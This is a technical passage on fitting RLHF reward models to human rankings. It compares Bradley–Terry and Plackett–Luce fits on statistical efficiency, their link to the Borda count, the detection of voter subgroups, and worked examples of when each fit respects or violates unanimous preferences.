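The agreement depends on the strong assumption that people's rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model with finite rewards. Under this model, every possible ranking has a positive probability, so voters in a large enough population will disagree about every pair. A unanimous preference in a large electorate is therefore evidence against the model, as is a majority cycle too large to be a sampling accident. The conflicts that the axioms are meant to settle mostly arise when the model is false.

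### Different limits when the model is false

When the model is misspecified, each fit still approaches a definite set of rewards as the data grow, but the two sets generally differ because no rewards can predict everything correctly and the two losses penalise different errors. The Bradley–Terry fit approaches the rewards that best predict the share of voters on each side of every pair, while the Plackett–Luce fit approaches those that best predict the choice at every stage.

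Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared a Plackett–Luce fit with one that splits each ranking into all its pairs. The pairwise fit was about as accurate on simulated Plackett–Luce data but did worse on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They suggest this is because Plackett–Luce describes those rankings poorly. They had no true worths for the sushi, so they used the Plackett–Luce fit to all 5,000 rankings as the standard. The experiment therefore measures how far the fits disagree and cannot show which is better. Part of the disagreement may also come from their use of the method of moments.

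Consistent breakings can also disagree with one another. The previous section considered two voters who rank a > b > c and c > b > a. Suppose a developer gives weight g₁ to comparisons from position 1 and g₂ to comparisons from position 2. Response b then loses to both a and c with weight g₁ and beats both with weight g₂. If a and c each have worth 1, the fitted worth of b is g₂/g₁. Zhao and Xia use these rankings as an example with g₁ = 1/3 and g₂ = 1/2, which gives b a worth of 1.5.

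| Fit to a > b > c and c > b > a | Worth of b |
|---|---|
| Position 1 only | falls towards 0 |
| Full breaking, equal weights | 1 |
| Plackett–Luce on whole rankings | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Zhao and Xia's weights, 1/3 and 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Khetan and Oh's weights, 1/2 and 1 | 2 |
| Position 2 only | grows without limit |

All of these fits would recover the true worths if voters followed the Plackett–Luce model, but on this profile they place b anywhere from last to first. A developer who chooses position weights for statistical accuracy is therefore also choosing a voting rule, perhaps unintentionally.

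### Full breaking and the Borda count

When all voters rank the same responses and rewards are unconstrained, full breaking with equal weights ranks the responses in Borda order. The first section derived this from the equality of predicted and actual wins. Writing out the likelihood also proves it and shows how much information the fit discards.

Let n voters each rank the same K responses. Write B(a) for a's Borda count. Full breaking then supplies exactly n comparisons of every pair. Grouping the terms of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood by response gives

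log-likelihood = Σ B(a) r(a) − n Σ log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where the first sum runs over responses and the second over pairs. The votes appear only in the Borda counts. Any two profiles with the same number of voters and the same Borda counts must therefore produce the same rewards, even if their pairwise majorities differ.

If a finite maximum exists, the response with the higher Borda count gets the higher reward. To see why, suppose that B(a) is greater than B(b) but a has the lower fitted reward. Swapping the two rewards leaves the second sum unchanged, because it includes every pair once and so does not depend on which response has which reward. The first sum rises by (B(a) − B(b)) × (r(b) − r(a)), which is positive. The swap therefore increases the likelihood, so the original rewards did not maximize it. The two rewards cannot be equal either, because a and b would then have the same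 number of predicted wins but different numbers of actual wins.

Halpern and colleagues credit the closest earlier statement of this result to Anderson and colleagues, and Siththaranjan and colleagues cite related work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. The proof requires every pair to be compared equally often. If voters see different slates, some pairs count more in the second sum, and swapping two rewards can change that sum. A response could then collect more wins because it appears on more slates, without earning a higher reward.

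The corresponding formula for Plackett–Luce is

log-likelihood = Σ S(a) r(a) − Σ log(total worth still on the slate),

where S(a) is the number of voters who do not rank a last, and the second sum runs over every stage of every ranking. Here the second sum also depends on the votes, so exchanging two rewards can change it and the proof fails.

Suppose n voters rank three responses. Let F be the number of voters who rank a given response first, and L the number who rank it last. The response's Borda count is n + F − L, so the Bradley–Terry fit depends only on F − L for each response. The Plackett–Luce fit depends on F and L separately, because the first choice determines which two responses reach the second stage. So only Plackett–Luce separates a from b in the two-voter profile, where a is ranked first once and last once, and b is ranked second twice.

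For three responses, both fits depend only on how often each response comes first, second and last. The first section's majority cycle came from three voters who rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. If all three reverse their rankings, every majority flips, but each response still comes first once, second once and last once. Both fits therefore give all three responses equal rewards before and after the reversal. With four or more responses, the Plackett–Luce fit also depends on which sets of responses voters place together at the bottom of their rankings, while the Bradley–Terry fit still depends only on the Borda counts.

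## What K-wise data gains when the model is true

When voters rank by Plackett–Luce, fitting whole rankings and fitting all their pairs lead to the same rewards, but one may need more data than the other. Zhu and colleagues worked out the difference for RLHF, and their result gives developers a reason to train on whole rankings.

### Error bounds for two estimators

Zhu and colleagues base their analysis on InstructGPT's procedure, with n slates of K responses and each slate ranked by one person. They assume that rewards are linear in d known features, that one set of true weights exists, and that every ranking follows Plackett–Luce with the rewards those weights produce.

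They compare the *PL fit*, which uses whole rankings, with the *split fit*, which applies Bradley–Terry to all the pairs in those rankings. They measure the error of each fit as the root mean square difference between the fitted and true reward gaps, over every pair of responses that shared a slate.

Their Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 bound this error. Apart from a small term for features that the data barely cover, the bounds below hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

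PL fit: error ≤ C × (K² / γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

split fit: error ≤ C × (1 / γ′) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant, and γ and γ′ depend only on how large the rewards can be. Quadrupling the number of rankings halves both bounds.

The factor K², which appears in the paper as K⁴ under the square root, makes the PL guarantee worse as people rank more responses, reaching 81 at K = 9. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it comes from a loose step in their proof. There is reason to agree, because a developer could keep one random pair from each ranking and discard the rest. The error bound for the resulting pairwise data does not contain K, so the extra information in a longer ranking cannot make the rewards harder to learn. The factor also matters less for the short slates they have in mind, and they cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options. For a fixed K, the error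 still shrinks at the same rate as n grows.

An upper bound only limits how bad an estimator can be, so these two bounds don't show which fit is better. Theorem 4.3 allows a direct comparison for large n, because it gives the variance that each fit's errors approach after scaling by √n. For the PL fit, this variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to a change in the weights. By a classical result, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The split fit generally has a larger variance because it treats overlapping comparisons as independent.

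Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with slates of four and nine responses and between 10 and 500 rankings. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Both fits approached the true weights, but the PL fit had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four. The simulated voters followed Plackett–Luce exactly, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's assumptions.

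### How large the gain is

The theorem does not quantify the reduction in variance, but a short calculation does for a simple case. Suppose every response has its own free reward parameter and all K true rewards are equal. The information in a choice among m responses is then proportional to 1 − 1/m, which is 1/2 for a single pair. A ranking of three responses consists of a choice among all three, which contributes 2/3, and a choice between the remaining two, which contributes 1/2. The total of 7/6 is equivalent to about 2.33 independent comparisons of random pairs from the slate.

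The split fit extracts slightly less information. In a ranking of K responses, the number of others that a given response beats has variance (K² − 1)/12. If its K − 1 comparisons were independent, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The implied pairs therefore provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons, by a factor of (K + 1)/3.

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth to the PL fit, in independent pairs | Worth to the split fit | Extra rankings the split fit needs |
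|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 6% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 12% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 14% |

For InstructGPT's slates of four to nine responses, the split fit would have needed roughly 6 to 14% more rankings to match the precision of the PL fit. The difference stays below a third however long the slate is. It changes somewhat when rewards are unequal. With worths of 4, 2 and 1, the split fit needs between 1% and 8% more rankings, depending on which of the three reward gaps the developer wants to estimate. The PL fit's advantage is small, and an error in the model could easily outweigh it.

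### Why accurate rewards can still lead to bad choices

The response with the highest fitted reward may not be a good one, even when the average error is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which always picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because the fitted rewards of responses that rarely appear in the data are so uncertain that one of them can be the highest by chance.

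Their remedy is pessimism, meaning that the developer scores each way of choosing responses by the lowest expected reward it would get under any set of weights that is plausible given the data. A response with little evidence behind it then scores poorly, and the loss in the four-response case shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The same problem can arise with longer rankings, since pairs are the special case K = 2. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying InstructGPT's penalty on drifting from the starting model, which also discourages responses unlike those in the data.

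### What longer rankings buy

If the K² in the first bound is an artefact, a better analysis should show that longer rankings help. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) provides such an analysis for a developer who can choose each slate after seeing earlier answers. The algorithm starts with the pair of responses whose comparison would be most informative and adds responses as long as the slate's average uncertainty does not fall. After T rankings of K responses each, the expected reward of the chosen response is at most about d/√(KT) below the best, ignoring logarithms and terms that vanish faster. Going from pairs to slates of eight therefore halves this bound. Lee, Yi and Oh also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about d/(K√T), so the true benefit of a larger K may be greater.

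Lee and colleagues prove the same leading bound for the PL loss and for split pairs. In their analysis, the benefit of longer rankings therefore comes from collecting them and remains if a developer splits them into pairs. In a simulation with 100 prompts, 100 responses and slates of up to five, the shortfall after 200 rankings was 0.04 with the PL loss and 0.02 with split pairs. The two versions choose different slates, so this does not contradict Theorem 4.3. Lee and colleagues attribute the larger shortfall with the PL loss to the approximations that version needs to choose its slates.

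They also tested the split version on answers to search questions and on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each prompt. Performance improved as the maximum slate size rose from two to seven. However, they generated the rankings with an existing reward model and treated its scores as the true rewards, so the experiment did not test disagreement among people.

How much of a slate a person ranks matters more than how many responses the slate contains. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) studies how many slates a learner must show to rank n items to a given accuracy. Larger slates bring essentially no improvement over pairs if people name only their favourite, but having people rank their top m reduces the number of slates needed by a factor of m. In robotics, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found a similar pattern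 in a driving task and a lunar-landing game. With 25 questions per run, the learner learned the reward as well from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five.

A developer can also reduce the annotation needed by choosing carefully which slates to have ranked. With 100 responses, there are about 75 million possible slates of five. *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, by Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, uses D-optimal design to choose the slates whose rankings would together give the most precise estimate of the rewards.

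These results measure data by the number of rankings, but developers pay for annotators' time. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that rankings place a greater burden on annotators than pairs. By the table above, ranking nine responses is worthwhile if it takes less time than about 12 separate comparisons and people do it equally carefully. The calculation changes when a machine does the ranking. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses a vision-language model to rank clips of a simulated robot, then fits the robot's reward to those rankings by Plackett–Luce. The paper argues that splitting the rankings into pairs would discard the joint structure of each ranking. If the vision-language model's rankings followed Plackett–Luce, keeping that structure would gain only the few percent calculated above.

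### Finding groups in a mixed population

The joint structure is much more useful when the population contains groups with different preferences. Suppose half of all voters prefer short replies and half prefer long ones. Short, medium and long replies have worths of 4, 2 and 1 for the first group, and 1, 2 and 4 for the second. The first group prefers short to medium two thirds of the time and the second group one third of the time, so the whole population splits evenly. It also splits evenly on the other two pairs. From pairwise data alone, these voters are indistinguishable from people who do not care about length.

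Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) use this kind of mirror-image population in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that one pairwise choice per person cannot reveal the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers that an even split may also arise because annotators had no preference but had to choose.

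The tie breaks if each voter in the example names a favourite among all three replies. Medium then gets 2/7 of the votes, or 29%, and the other two get 36% each, whereas indifferent voters would give each reply a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometrics theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, under which one such choice per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes linear rewards, enough variety in response features, and no link between a person's preferences and the slate they see. It also rules out distributions with too many extreme preferences.

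Pairwise comparisons can do the same if each person answers many of them and the developer knows which answers came from the same person. But each person must answer at least as many varied comparisons as there are features. Lee and colleagues took 2,048 features from a small language model, so each person would have to answer at least 2,048 comparisons.

To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. They sorted the users into groups and trained a separate language model for each group. For the two opposed personalities, the best model predicted preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when users chose between two options, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. Accuracy on the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the true groups were known, accuracy was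 71 to 77%, so a third option made the groups detectable in practice but still not easy to find.

Rankings of three responses are not enough to identify two groups when the rewards share no features. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, let each group assign any worth to each response. They prove that rankings of at most 2k − 1 responses cannot in general identify k groups. Two groups therefore need rankings of four, which they prove are sufficient. Three are enough in the linear model because the same few weights apply to every slate, so each new slate gives more information about the same unknowns.

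*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that a developer can tell apart from rankings of four responses but not from rankings of three. In the first population, half the voters rank a > b > c > d and half rank b > a > d > c. In the second, half rank a > b > d > c and half rank b > a > c > d. If voters rank only three of the responses, both populations give the same rankings in the same proportions. The populations differ only in whether the voters who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, and a developer can see that only when the same person ranks all four.

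A single fitted reward cannot show that the voters who disagree about length form two groups with strong and opposite tastes, even though their full rankings reveal this. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward. A Plackett–Luce fit to the full rankings gives the medium reply 1.06 times the worth of each of the other two (the positive solution of 7x² + 2x = 10), so its reward is only 0.06 higher.

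To keep that information, a developer has to fit several rewards at once. Li and colleagues fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which gives each group its own rewards and estimates which group each ranking came from. They tested it on data with several groups of annotators or several criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. On average, it improved the accuracy of the groupings by 43.7% and of the predicted rankings by 15.2% over a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Someone must still decide how to combine the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues propose training one model to minimise the largest loss for any group, which is itself a voting rule.

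### From efficiency to aggregation

It is tempting to conclude from Theorem 4.3 that Plackett–Luce is also the better way to combine people's preferences. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Each response has one true reward, and every voter's ranking is a noisy measurement of the true rewards.
2. The noise follows Plackett–Luce.
3. The best way to combine rankings is the one that estimates the true rewards most accurately.
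4. With enough data, the PL fit estimates them most accurately.

Zhu and colleagues prove the fourth premise by assuming the first two. Those assumptions may be reasonable when annotators judge something like whether a calculation is correct. When voters hold different values, the first premise is false, and the third refers to something that doesn't exist. A small variance then means only that the fit converges quickly to its own limit. For the voters who disagree about length, more data would narrow the PL fit's uncertainty around the 0.06 advantage for medium replies, which is not in either group's rewards.

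A single fit to pairs does not estimate the average of all voters' rewards, so defining the true reward as that average does not rescue the first premise. Suppose 60% of voters choose a over b. This share results if every voter has a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of a. It also results if 80% of voters have a gap of 1.10 in favour of a and the other 20% have a gap of 10 in favour of b, but then the average favours b by 1.12. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous preferences of this kind. *The Sign Estimator* describes the resulting distortion, in which standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

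Choices among three or more responses could reveal the average of people's preferences, under the conditions of Fox and colleagues' theorem. But the developer would have to estimate the whole distribution of preferences and then average it, which a single Plackett–Luce (PL) fit does not do. A defender of the single fit could define the target as whatever rewards best predict the rankings under PL. The fit would then be right by definition, but choosing that target would amount to choosing the PL fit as the voting rule.

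## Unanimous preferences when every response has its own reward

Pareto optimality (PO), a minimal requirement for a voting rule, means respecting every unanimous preference. When each response has its own reward and the rankings are complete, Bradley–Terry satisfies PO because it orders responses by Borda count. Plackett–Luce does not follow the Borda count, so showing that it satisfies PO requires a separate proof.

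### Swapping two worths

Suppose n voters each rank the same K responses, and all place a above b. If the Plackett–Luce likelihood has a finite maximum, a's worth there is at least b's. If b's worth were greater, swapping the two worths would raise the likelihood, which is impossible at a maximum.

To see why it rises, add a factor of w/w = 1 to each ranking's probability for the last response, which has no rivals left. Every ranking now has K factors, and its numerators multiply to the product of all K worths. The swap doesn't change that product. The denominators are the total worths still on the slate at each stage:

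- While a and b are both on the slate, the total includes both worths, so the swap has no effect.
- After a leaves and until b leaves, the total includes b's worth but not a's. The swap puts the smaller worth in place of the larger, so the total shrinks.
- After b leaves, the total includes neither.

Every voter ranks a above b, so every ranking has at least one stage at which b remains and a is gone. Swapping their worths so that a has the larger one therefore raises the probability of every ranking. For example, if a, b and c have worths 1, 2 and 4, the ranking a > c > b has probability 1/7 × 4/6 × 2/2 = 0.095. After the swap, it has probability 2/7 × 4/5 × 1/1 = 0.229.

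The swap does not rule out a tie between a and b, but the gradient does. With the extra factor, each response wins exactly one stage in every ranking, so at the maximum, where the gradient is zero, a and b must each have n expected wins. If their worths were equal, they would have the same expected wins at every stage where both remain, and b would have additional expected wins at the stages after a is removed, so their totals could not both equal n.

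In the first section's example, all five voters preferred b to c. The Plackett–Luce fit gives b a reward 1.29 higher than c's, compared with 1.55 for Bradley–Terry.

### The condition for pairwise models

The same swap works for many pairwise models. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) studied fits in which a beats b with probability F(r(a) − r(b)), where F rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies F(t) + F(−t) = 1. The logistic function gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the normal distribution gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. They were motivated by a research team that had pooled many people's comparisons of kidney patients, fitted a single Bradley–Terry model, and used the result to help set priorities in a kidney exchange.

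Write #(a > b) for the number of recorded comparisons in which a beat b. Their Pareto condition applies to a and b if

#(a > b) > #(b > a),

and if, for every other response x,

#(a > x) > #(b > x) and #(x > a) < #(x > b).

The condition then requires r(a) ≥ r(b) at every maximum of the likelihood. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever F is strictly increasing.

They considered a simpler condition, that a should not rank below b if a has beaten b and never lost to it, but rejected it as too restrictive. Suppose a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. The simpler condition would force all three rewards to be equal. The Bradley–Terry fit instead puts a above b by 4.69, with c halfway between them, which seems more sensible.

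Their condition differs from PO because its inequalities are strict, so it may not cover a unanimous preference. In the five-voter example, it does not apply to b and c because they tie against a, each beating it twice. The swap still works, because the comparisons between b and c raise the likelihood and ties against other responses leave it unchanged. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, also found the condition too strict. In the reviewer's example, a beats b 100 times to 1, but the condition does not apply because x has beaten a 100 times and b only 99 times.

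In another respect the condition is stronger than PO, because it also covers pairs on which voters disagree, and Plackett–Luce can violate it on such pairs. Suppose four voters rank a > b > c, four rank c > b > a and one ranks a > c > b. Five of the nine prefer a to b, and five prefer a to c but only four prefer b to c, so the condition requires a to rank at least as high as b. Bradley–Terry satisfies this and puts b last. Plackett–Luce gives a, b and c worths of 1, 1.06 and 0.89, which puts b first. But when every voter gives a complete ranking and all agree on a pair, the two likelihoods always put that pair in the same order.

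Noothigattu and colleagues tested three more axioms. Monotonicity requires that an extra win for a over b never lower a, or raise b, relative to any other response. The fit satisfies monotonicity if F is also differentiable and log-concave, as it is for Bradley–Terry. The fit fails pairwise majority consistency. It also fails separability, which requires that if the fits to two datasets both put a above c, the fit to the pooled data does too.

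### When the rewards have no finite maximum

The proofs so far assume that the likelihood reaches its maximum at finite rewards, but when one group of responses beats the rest in every ranking, the reward gap between the groups grows indefinitely. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *Fraction-like ratings from preferential voting*, analyse the limit for the pairwise fit. In one of their examples, 60 voters rank a > b > c > d and 40 rank b > a > d > c. As the likelihood approaches its upper bound, a's share of the total worth approaches 0.6 and b's approaches 0.4, while the shares of c and d approach zero.

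A ranking read from these limiting shares can miss a unanimous preference. If every voter ranks a > b > c, the shares approach 1, 0 and 0, so b and c appear to tie. Ge and colleagues avoid this by accepting any ranking that comes from rewards arbitrarily close to optimal. With free rewards and complete rankings, both fits then satisfy PO, because the likelihood stays at least a fixed distance below its upper bound whenever c's reward equals or exceeds b's.

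Developers can also make the maximum finite by subtracting a penalty, such as a multiple of the sum of squared rewards, from the log-likelihood. Swapping two rewards does not change this penalty, so the proof still works. The penalty also has the same derivative with respect to each of two tied rewards, so the gradient still rules out ties. But the size of the gap between rewards now depends on how many people voted. If there are only two responses, every voter prefers a to b, and the penalty is half the sum of squared rewards, the gap is 1.63 with five voters and 5.25 with 500.

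A penalty that favours some responses can violate Pareto optimality (PO). For example, the penalty might be half the squared distance from an earlier model's rewards, which put b above a by 2. If the only voter prefers a to b, the new fit still puts b ahead by 0.67. Two such voters produce a tie, and three put a ahead by 0.40. Fine-tuning an existing reward model and stopping early could cause the same problem.

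A loss can weight responses unequally and still satisfy PO. Halpern and colleagues describe a Bradley–Terry loss that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. Each response's weight multiplies both its comparisons and its penalty, so the weight cancels when the gradient is set to zero. The loss then satisfies PO if the shares for every pair come from the whole population.

### When voters see different slates

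Complete rankings matter more than a finite maximum. Suppose some voters rank a > b > c and the others rank c > a > b, so that all of them prefer a to b. A developer shows each voter one pair:

| Pair | Voters who rank a > b > c | Voters who rank c > a > b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 | a wins 1–0 |
| b and c | 9 | 1 | b wins 9–1 |
| c and a | 1 | 9 | c wins 9–1 |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives b a reward 2.84 higher than a's, with c's halfway between. It predicts that b would beat a 94% of the time, although no voter prefers b to a. This error arises because the voters who compared b with c mostly dislike c, while those who compared a with c mostly like c best. Voter identity isn't an input to the model, so the fit attributes the difference to a and b. If everything else stayed the same, eight unanimous comparisons between a and b would make them tie, and a ninth would put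 a ahead.

The theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues does not cover this dataset, because it records one win for a over c and nine for b over c. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains that a single set of rewards can match the log odds for every pair only if those log odds sum to zero around every cycle. Otherwise, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the developer compares and how often.

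The developer asked only one voter about a and b, so the data arguably don't record a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy define PO to apply only to pairs that every voter has compared, but the fit can fail this version too. Suppose one voter ranks a > b > x > y > z and another ranks x > y > z > a > b. Both compare a with b and prefer a. The developer then asks only the first voter to compare b with each of x, y and z, and only the second to compare a with each of them. Response b ends up with three wins and a with two, and the fit gives b a reward 0.58 higher than a's.

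The fit can contradict a unanimous preference even when every pair is compared equally often. Suppose half the voters rank a > b > c > d and half rank c > d > a > b, so all of them prefer a to b, and the developer collects ten comparisons of each pair. If only voters from the first half compare b with c and d, and only voters from the second half compare a with c and d, then b has 20 wins and a has 10. Because each pair has the same number of comparisons, the fit ranks responses by their number of wins and puts b above a.

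Accurate shares don't guarantee that the fit will respect a unanimous preference either. Suppose four voters rank a > b > d > c, five rank c > a > b > d and one ranks d > a > b > c, so all ten prefer a to b. All ten compare a with c and c with d, which both split 5–5, and b with d, which favors b 9–1. Only one voter compares a with b. Every result matches the share among all ten voters, but the fit gives b a reward 0.98 higher than a's, because a and b were mostly compared with different responses.

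Separability fails for a similar reason. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats c by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b also beats a by 100 to 1. A model fitted to either dataset alone ranks a above c, but a model fitted to both ranks c above a, because the pooled data contain a chain of lopsided wins from c through b to a.

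With slates of two, Plackett–Luce is the Bradley–Terry model, so it has all of these failures, and longer slates do not remove them. Suppose ten voters who rank a > b > c > d see only b, c and d, while ten who rank c > d > a > b see only a, c and d. One more voter, who ranks a > b > c > d, sees a, b and c. The Plackett–Luce fit to these 21 rankings gives b a reward 7.7 higher than a's, although all 21 voters prefer a to b. Splitting the rankings into pairs also puts b above a.

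A unanimous pair is safe if every slate that contains either response contains both. The swap argument then applies to each ranking, however much the slates differ otherwise. This condition holds when everyone who sees a prompt ranks the same set of responses, but designs that draw each voter's slate from a larger pool, or choose the next slate based on earlier answers, do not guarantee it.

For a larger pool, the developer can balance the slates by ensuring that whenever a voter sees a without b, the same voter, or an equally large group with the same preferences, also sees that slate with b in a's place. Each voter then ranks b no higher in its slate than a in the matching one, so the swap argument applies to the two slates together. As long as a and b also share some slates, a gets the higher reward. Drawing slates uniformly at random, independently of who will rank them, achieves this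 balance on average. For pairs, under Halpern and colleagues' Borda theorem, the developer can also draw some responses more often than others, provided that both members of each pair come independently from the same distribution and the voters are a random sample.

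## Unanimous preferences when rewards depend on features

When each response's reward can be set independently and the rankings are complete, the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce fits both respect every unanimous preference. The proof swaps the rewards of two responses and leaves the others unchanged. A reward model that computes rewards from features usually can't make that swap, because changing one response's reward requires changing weights that also determine the others.

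### The theorem for pairwise losses

As the first section mentioned, Ge and colleagues proved that a pairwise fit can reverse a unanimous preference when rewards are linear. In their model, each voter also ranks the responses by some weighted sum of the features. The developer sees every voter's complete ranking and chooses the weights that minimise

total loss = Σ n(a > b) × ℓ(r(b) − r(a)).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses, n(a > b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b, and ℓ is the loss function. Theorem 3.1 assumes that ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. For every such loss, there are responses and voters for which the fit violates both Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC).

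The first condition excludes losses that all-zero weights minimise. The Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + e^x), meets both conditions. So do the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x), which is zero once the gap reaches 1 in the right direction, and the squared loss (1 + x)², which is zero only when that gap is exactly 1.

The proof starts with three responses whose features are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks a > b > c and everyone else ranks them in reverse. For a suitable majority size, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight. With a two-thirds majority, for example, the Bradley–Terry weights are about (0.47, 0).

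Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, placing c′ at (−ε, δε) for small positive ε and δ. If the copies were identical to the originals, the total loss would be four times the old loss plus a constant, so the best weights would not change. Moving the copies slightly barely changes those weights. The fit therefore ranks c′ below c, since c′ has less of the first feature and the second feature adds too little to make up for it. Yet every voter in the example prefers c′ to c.

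Nasipuri and colleagues point out a correctable mistake in Ge and colleagues' proof. The proof gives the majority the weights (1, 1), which would put c′ below c by (1 − δ)ε. The weights (1, 2/δ) produce the intended ranking, so the theorem still holds.

The theorem does not cover Plackett–Luce for slates of three or more items, because the loss does not split into a separate term for each reward gap. For the ranking a > b > c, the first-stage loss is log(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)) + e^(r(c) − r(a))), which depends on both gaps jointly. Whether fits to whole rankings have the same failure is therefore a separate question.

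### Four responses that both fits get wrong

A small example settles it. Three voters rank four responses with two features each:

| Response | Features | Value to two voters with weights (1, 2) | Value to one voter with weights (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| b | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Two voters rank a > b > c′ > c, and the third ranks c′ > c > b > a, so all three prefer c′ to c. With fitted weights θ₁ and θ₂, the reward of c′ exceeds that of c by 0.01 × (θ₂ − θ₁). The fitted reward therefore matches the unanimous preference only if θ₂ is larger than θ₁.

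To find the weights approximately, let c′ coincide with c. The Bradley–Terry weights then solve

σ(θ₁ + θ₂) + σ(θ₁) = 4/3 and σ(θ₂) + 2σ(θ₁ + θ₂) = 2.

For Plackett–Luce, let A and B be the worths of a and b, and let S = A + B. The weights solve

3S/(S + 2) + 2B/(B + 2) + S/(S + 1) = 4 and 3A/(S + 2) + A/(S + 1) + A/S = 2.

| Fit | Weights as c′ approaches c | Weights with c′ at (−0.01, 0.01) | Reward of c minus reward of c′ |
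|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | (0.52, 0.36) | (0.51, 0.37) | 0.0014 |
| Plackett–Luce | (0.84, 0.04) | (0.82, 0.05) | 0.0077 |

Both fits rank c above c′, although all three voters prefer c′ to c. They also violate PMC, because the weights (1, 2) would produce the majority's ranking.

The errors are small because c and c′ have nearly the same features. With β at 10, the larger error would multiply the tuned model's odds of c over c′ by only 1.08. But the reversal can also happen when c and c′ are less alike. If c′ moves further out along the same line, to (−t, t), the Bradley–Terry fit reverses the pair until t reaches about 0.06, and the Plackett–Luce fit does so until t reaches about 0.34. A small difference in features can also matter a lot to voters. For example, one wrong digit in a drug dose may barely change a text's features.

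### Why disagreement causes the failure

Halpern and colleagues explain that each comparison pulls the fit towards both the right order and a wider gap. If all voters agreed on everything, the weights could grow without limit, and even c and c′ would end up in the right order. Disagreement stops this growth, because large weights that suit two voters incur a heavy loss on the third voter's comparisons.

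Hollender and Kraiczy compare the resulting limit to a budget. Comparisons with the largest feature differences have the most influence on the fitted weights. Raising the first weight by 0.1 widens the reward gap between b and c by 0.1, but changes the gap between c and c′ by only 0.001. The disputed pairs therefore almost entirely determine the weights, which in turn determine the order of c and c′.

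An explicit limit on the weights can cause the same failure with a single voter. In one version of Hollender and Kraiczy's example, a voter with weights (0.5, 1) compares x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.01, 0.01), and ranks x > z > y. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best Bradley–Terry fit is about (1.00, 0.004), which ranks y above z. This fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature because that feature separates x from the other two.

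The four-response example also shows why Plackett–Luce gives almost no weight to the second feature, which is the only difference between a and b. When all rewards start equal, each of the two majority rankings pushes a's reward above b's at a rate of 1/3, because it places a first and b second. The third voter places b third and a last, which pushes b's reward above a's at a rate of 1. The third voter therefore outweighs the other two on this pair, because Plackett–Luce gives most weight to the choice at the bottom of a ranking.

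If all three voters reverse their rankings, everyone prefers c to c′, and this emphasis helps. The Bradley–Terry weights change sign, so that fit again gets the pair wrong. The Plackett–Luce weights become about (−0.51, −1.02), which correctly put c above c′. So with linear rewards, either fit can violate a unanimous preference, and neither is always safer.

### Changing which comparisons the developer collects

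Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the right data can restore PO. When voters and rewards are both linear, a voter's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between the responses' features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, every difference has the same length, and at least two voters have different directions, then the fit satisfies PO for any loss that is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at zero. The guarantee also covers responses that nobody has compared.

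The proof uses the fact that, on such data, when two sets of weights have the same length, the one closer in direction to a voter's own weights gives a lower loss on that voter's comparisons. Suppose every voter prefers a to b but the fitted weights do not rank a above b. The developer could then tilt the weights towards the direction from b to a, keeping their length, in a way that brings them closer in direction to every voter's weights. This would lower the loss for every voter, so the original weights were not optimal.

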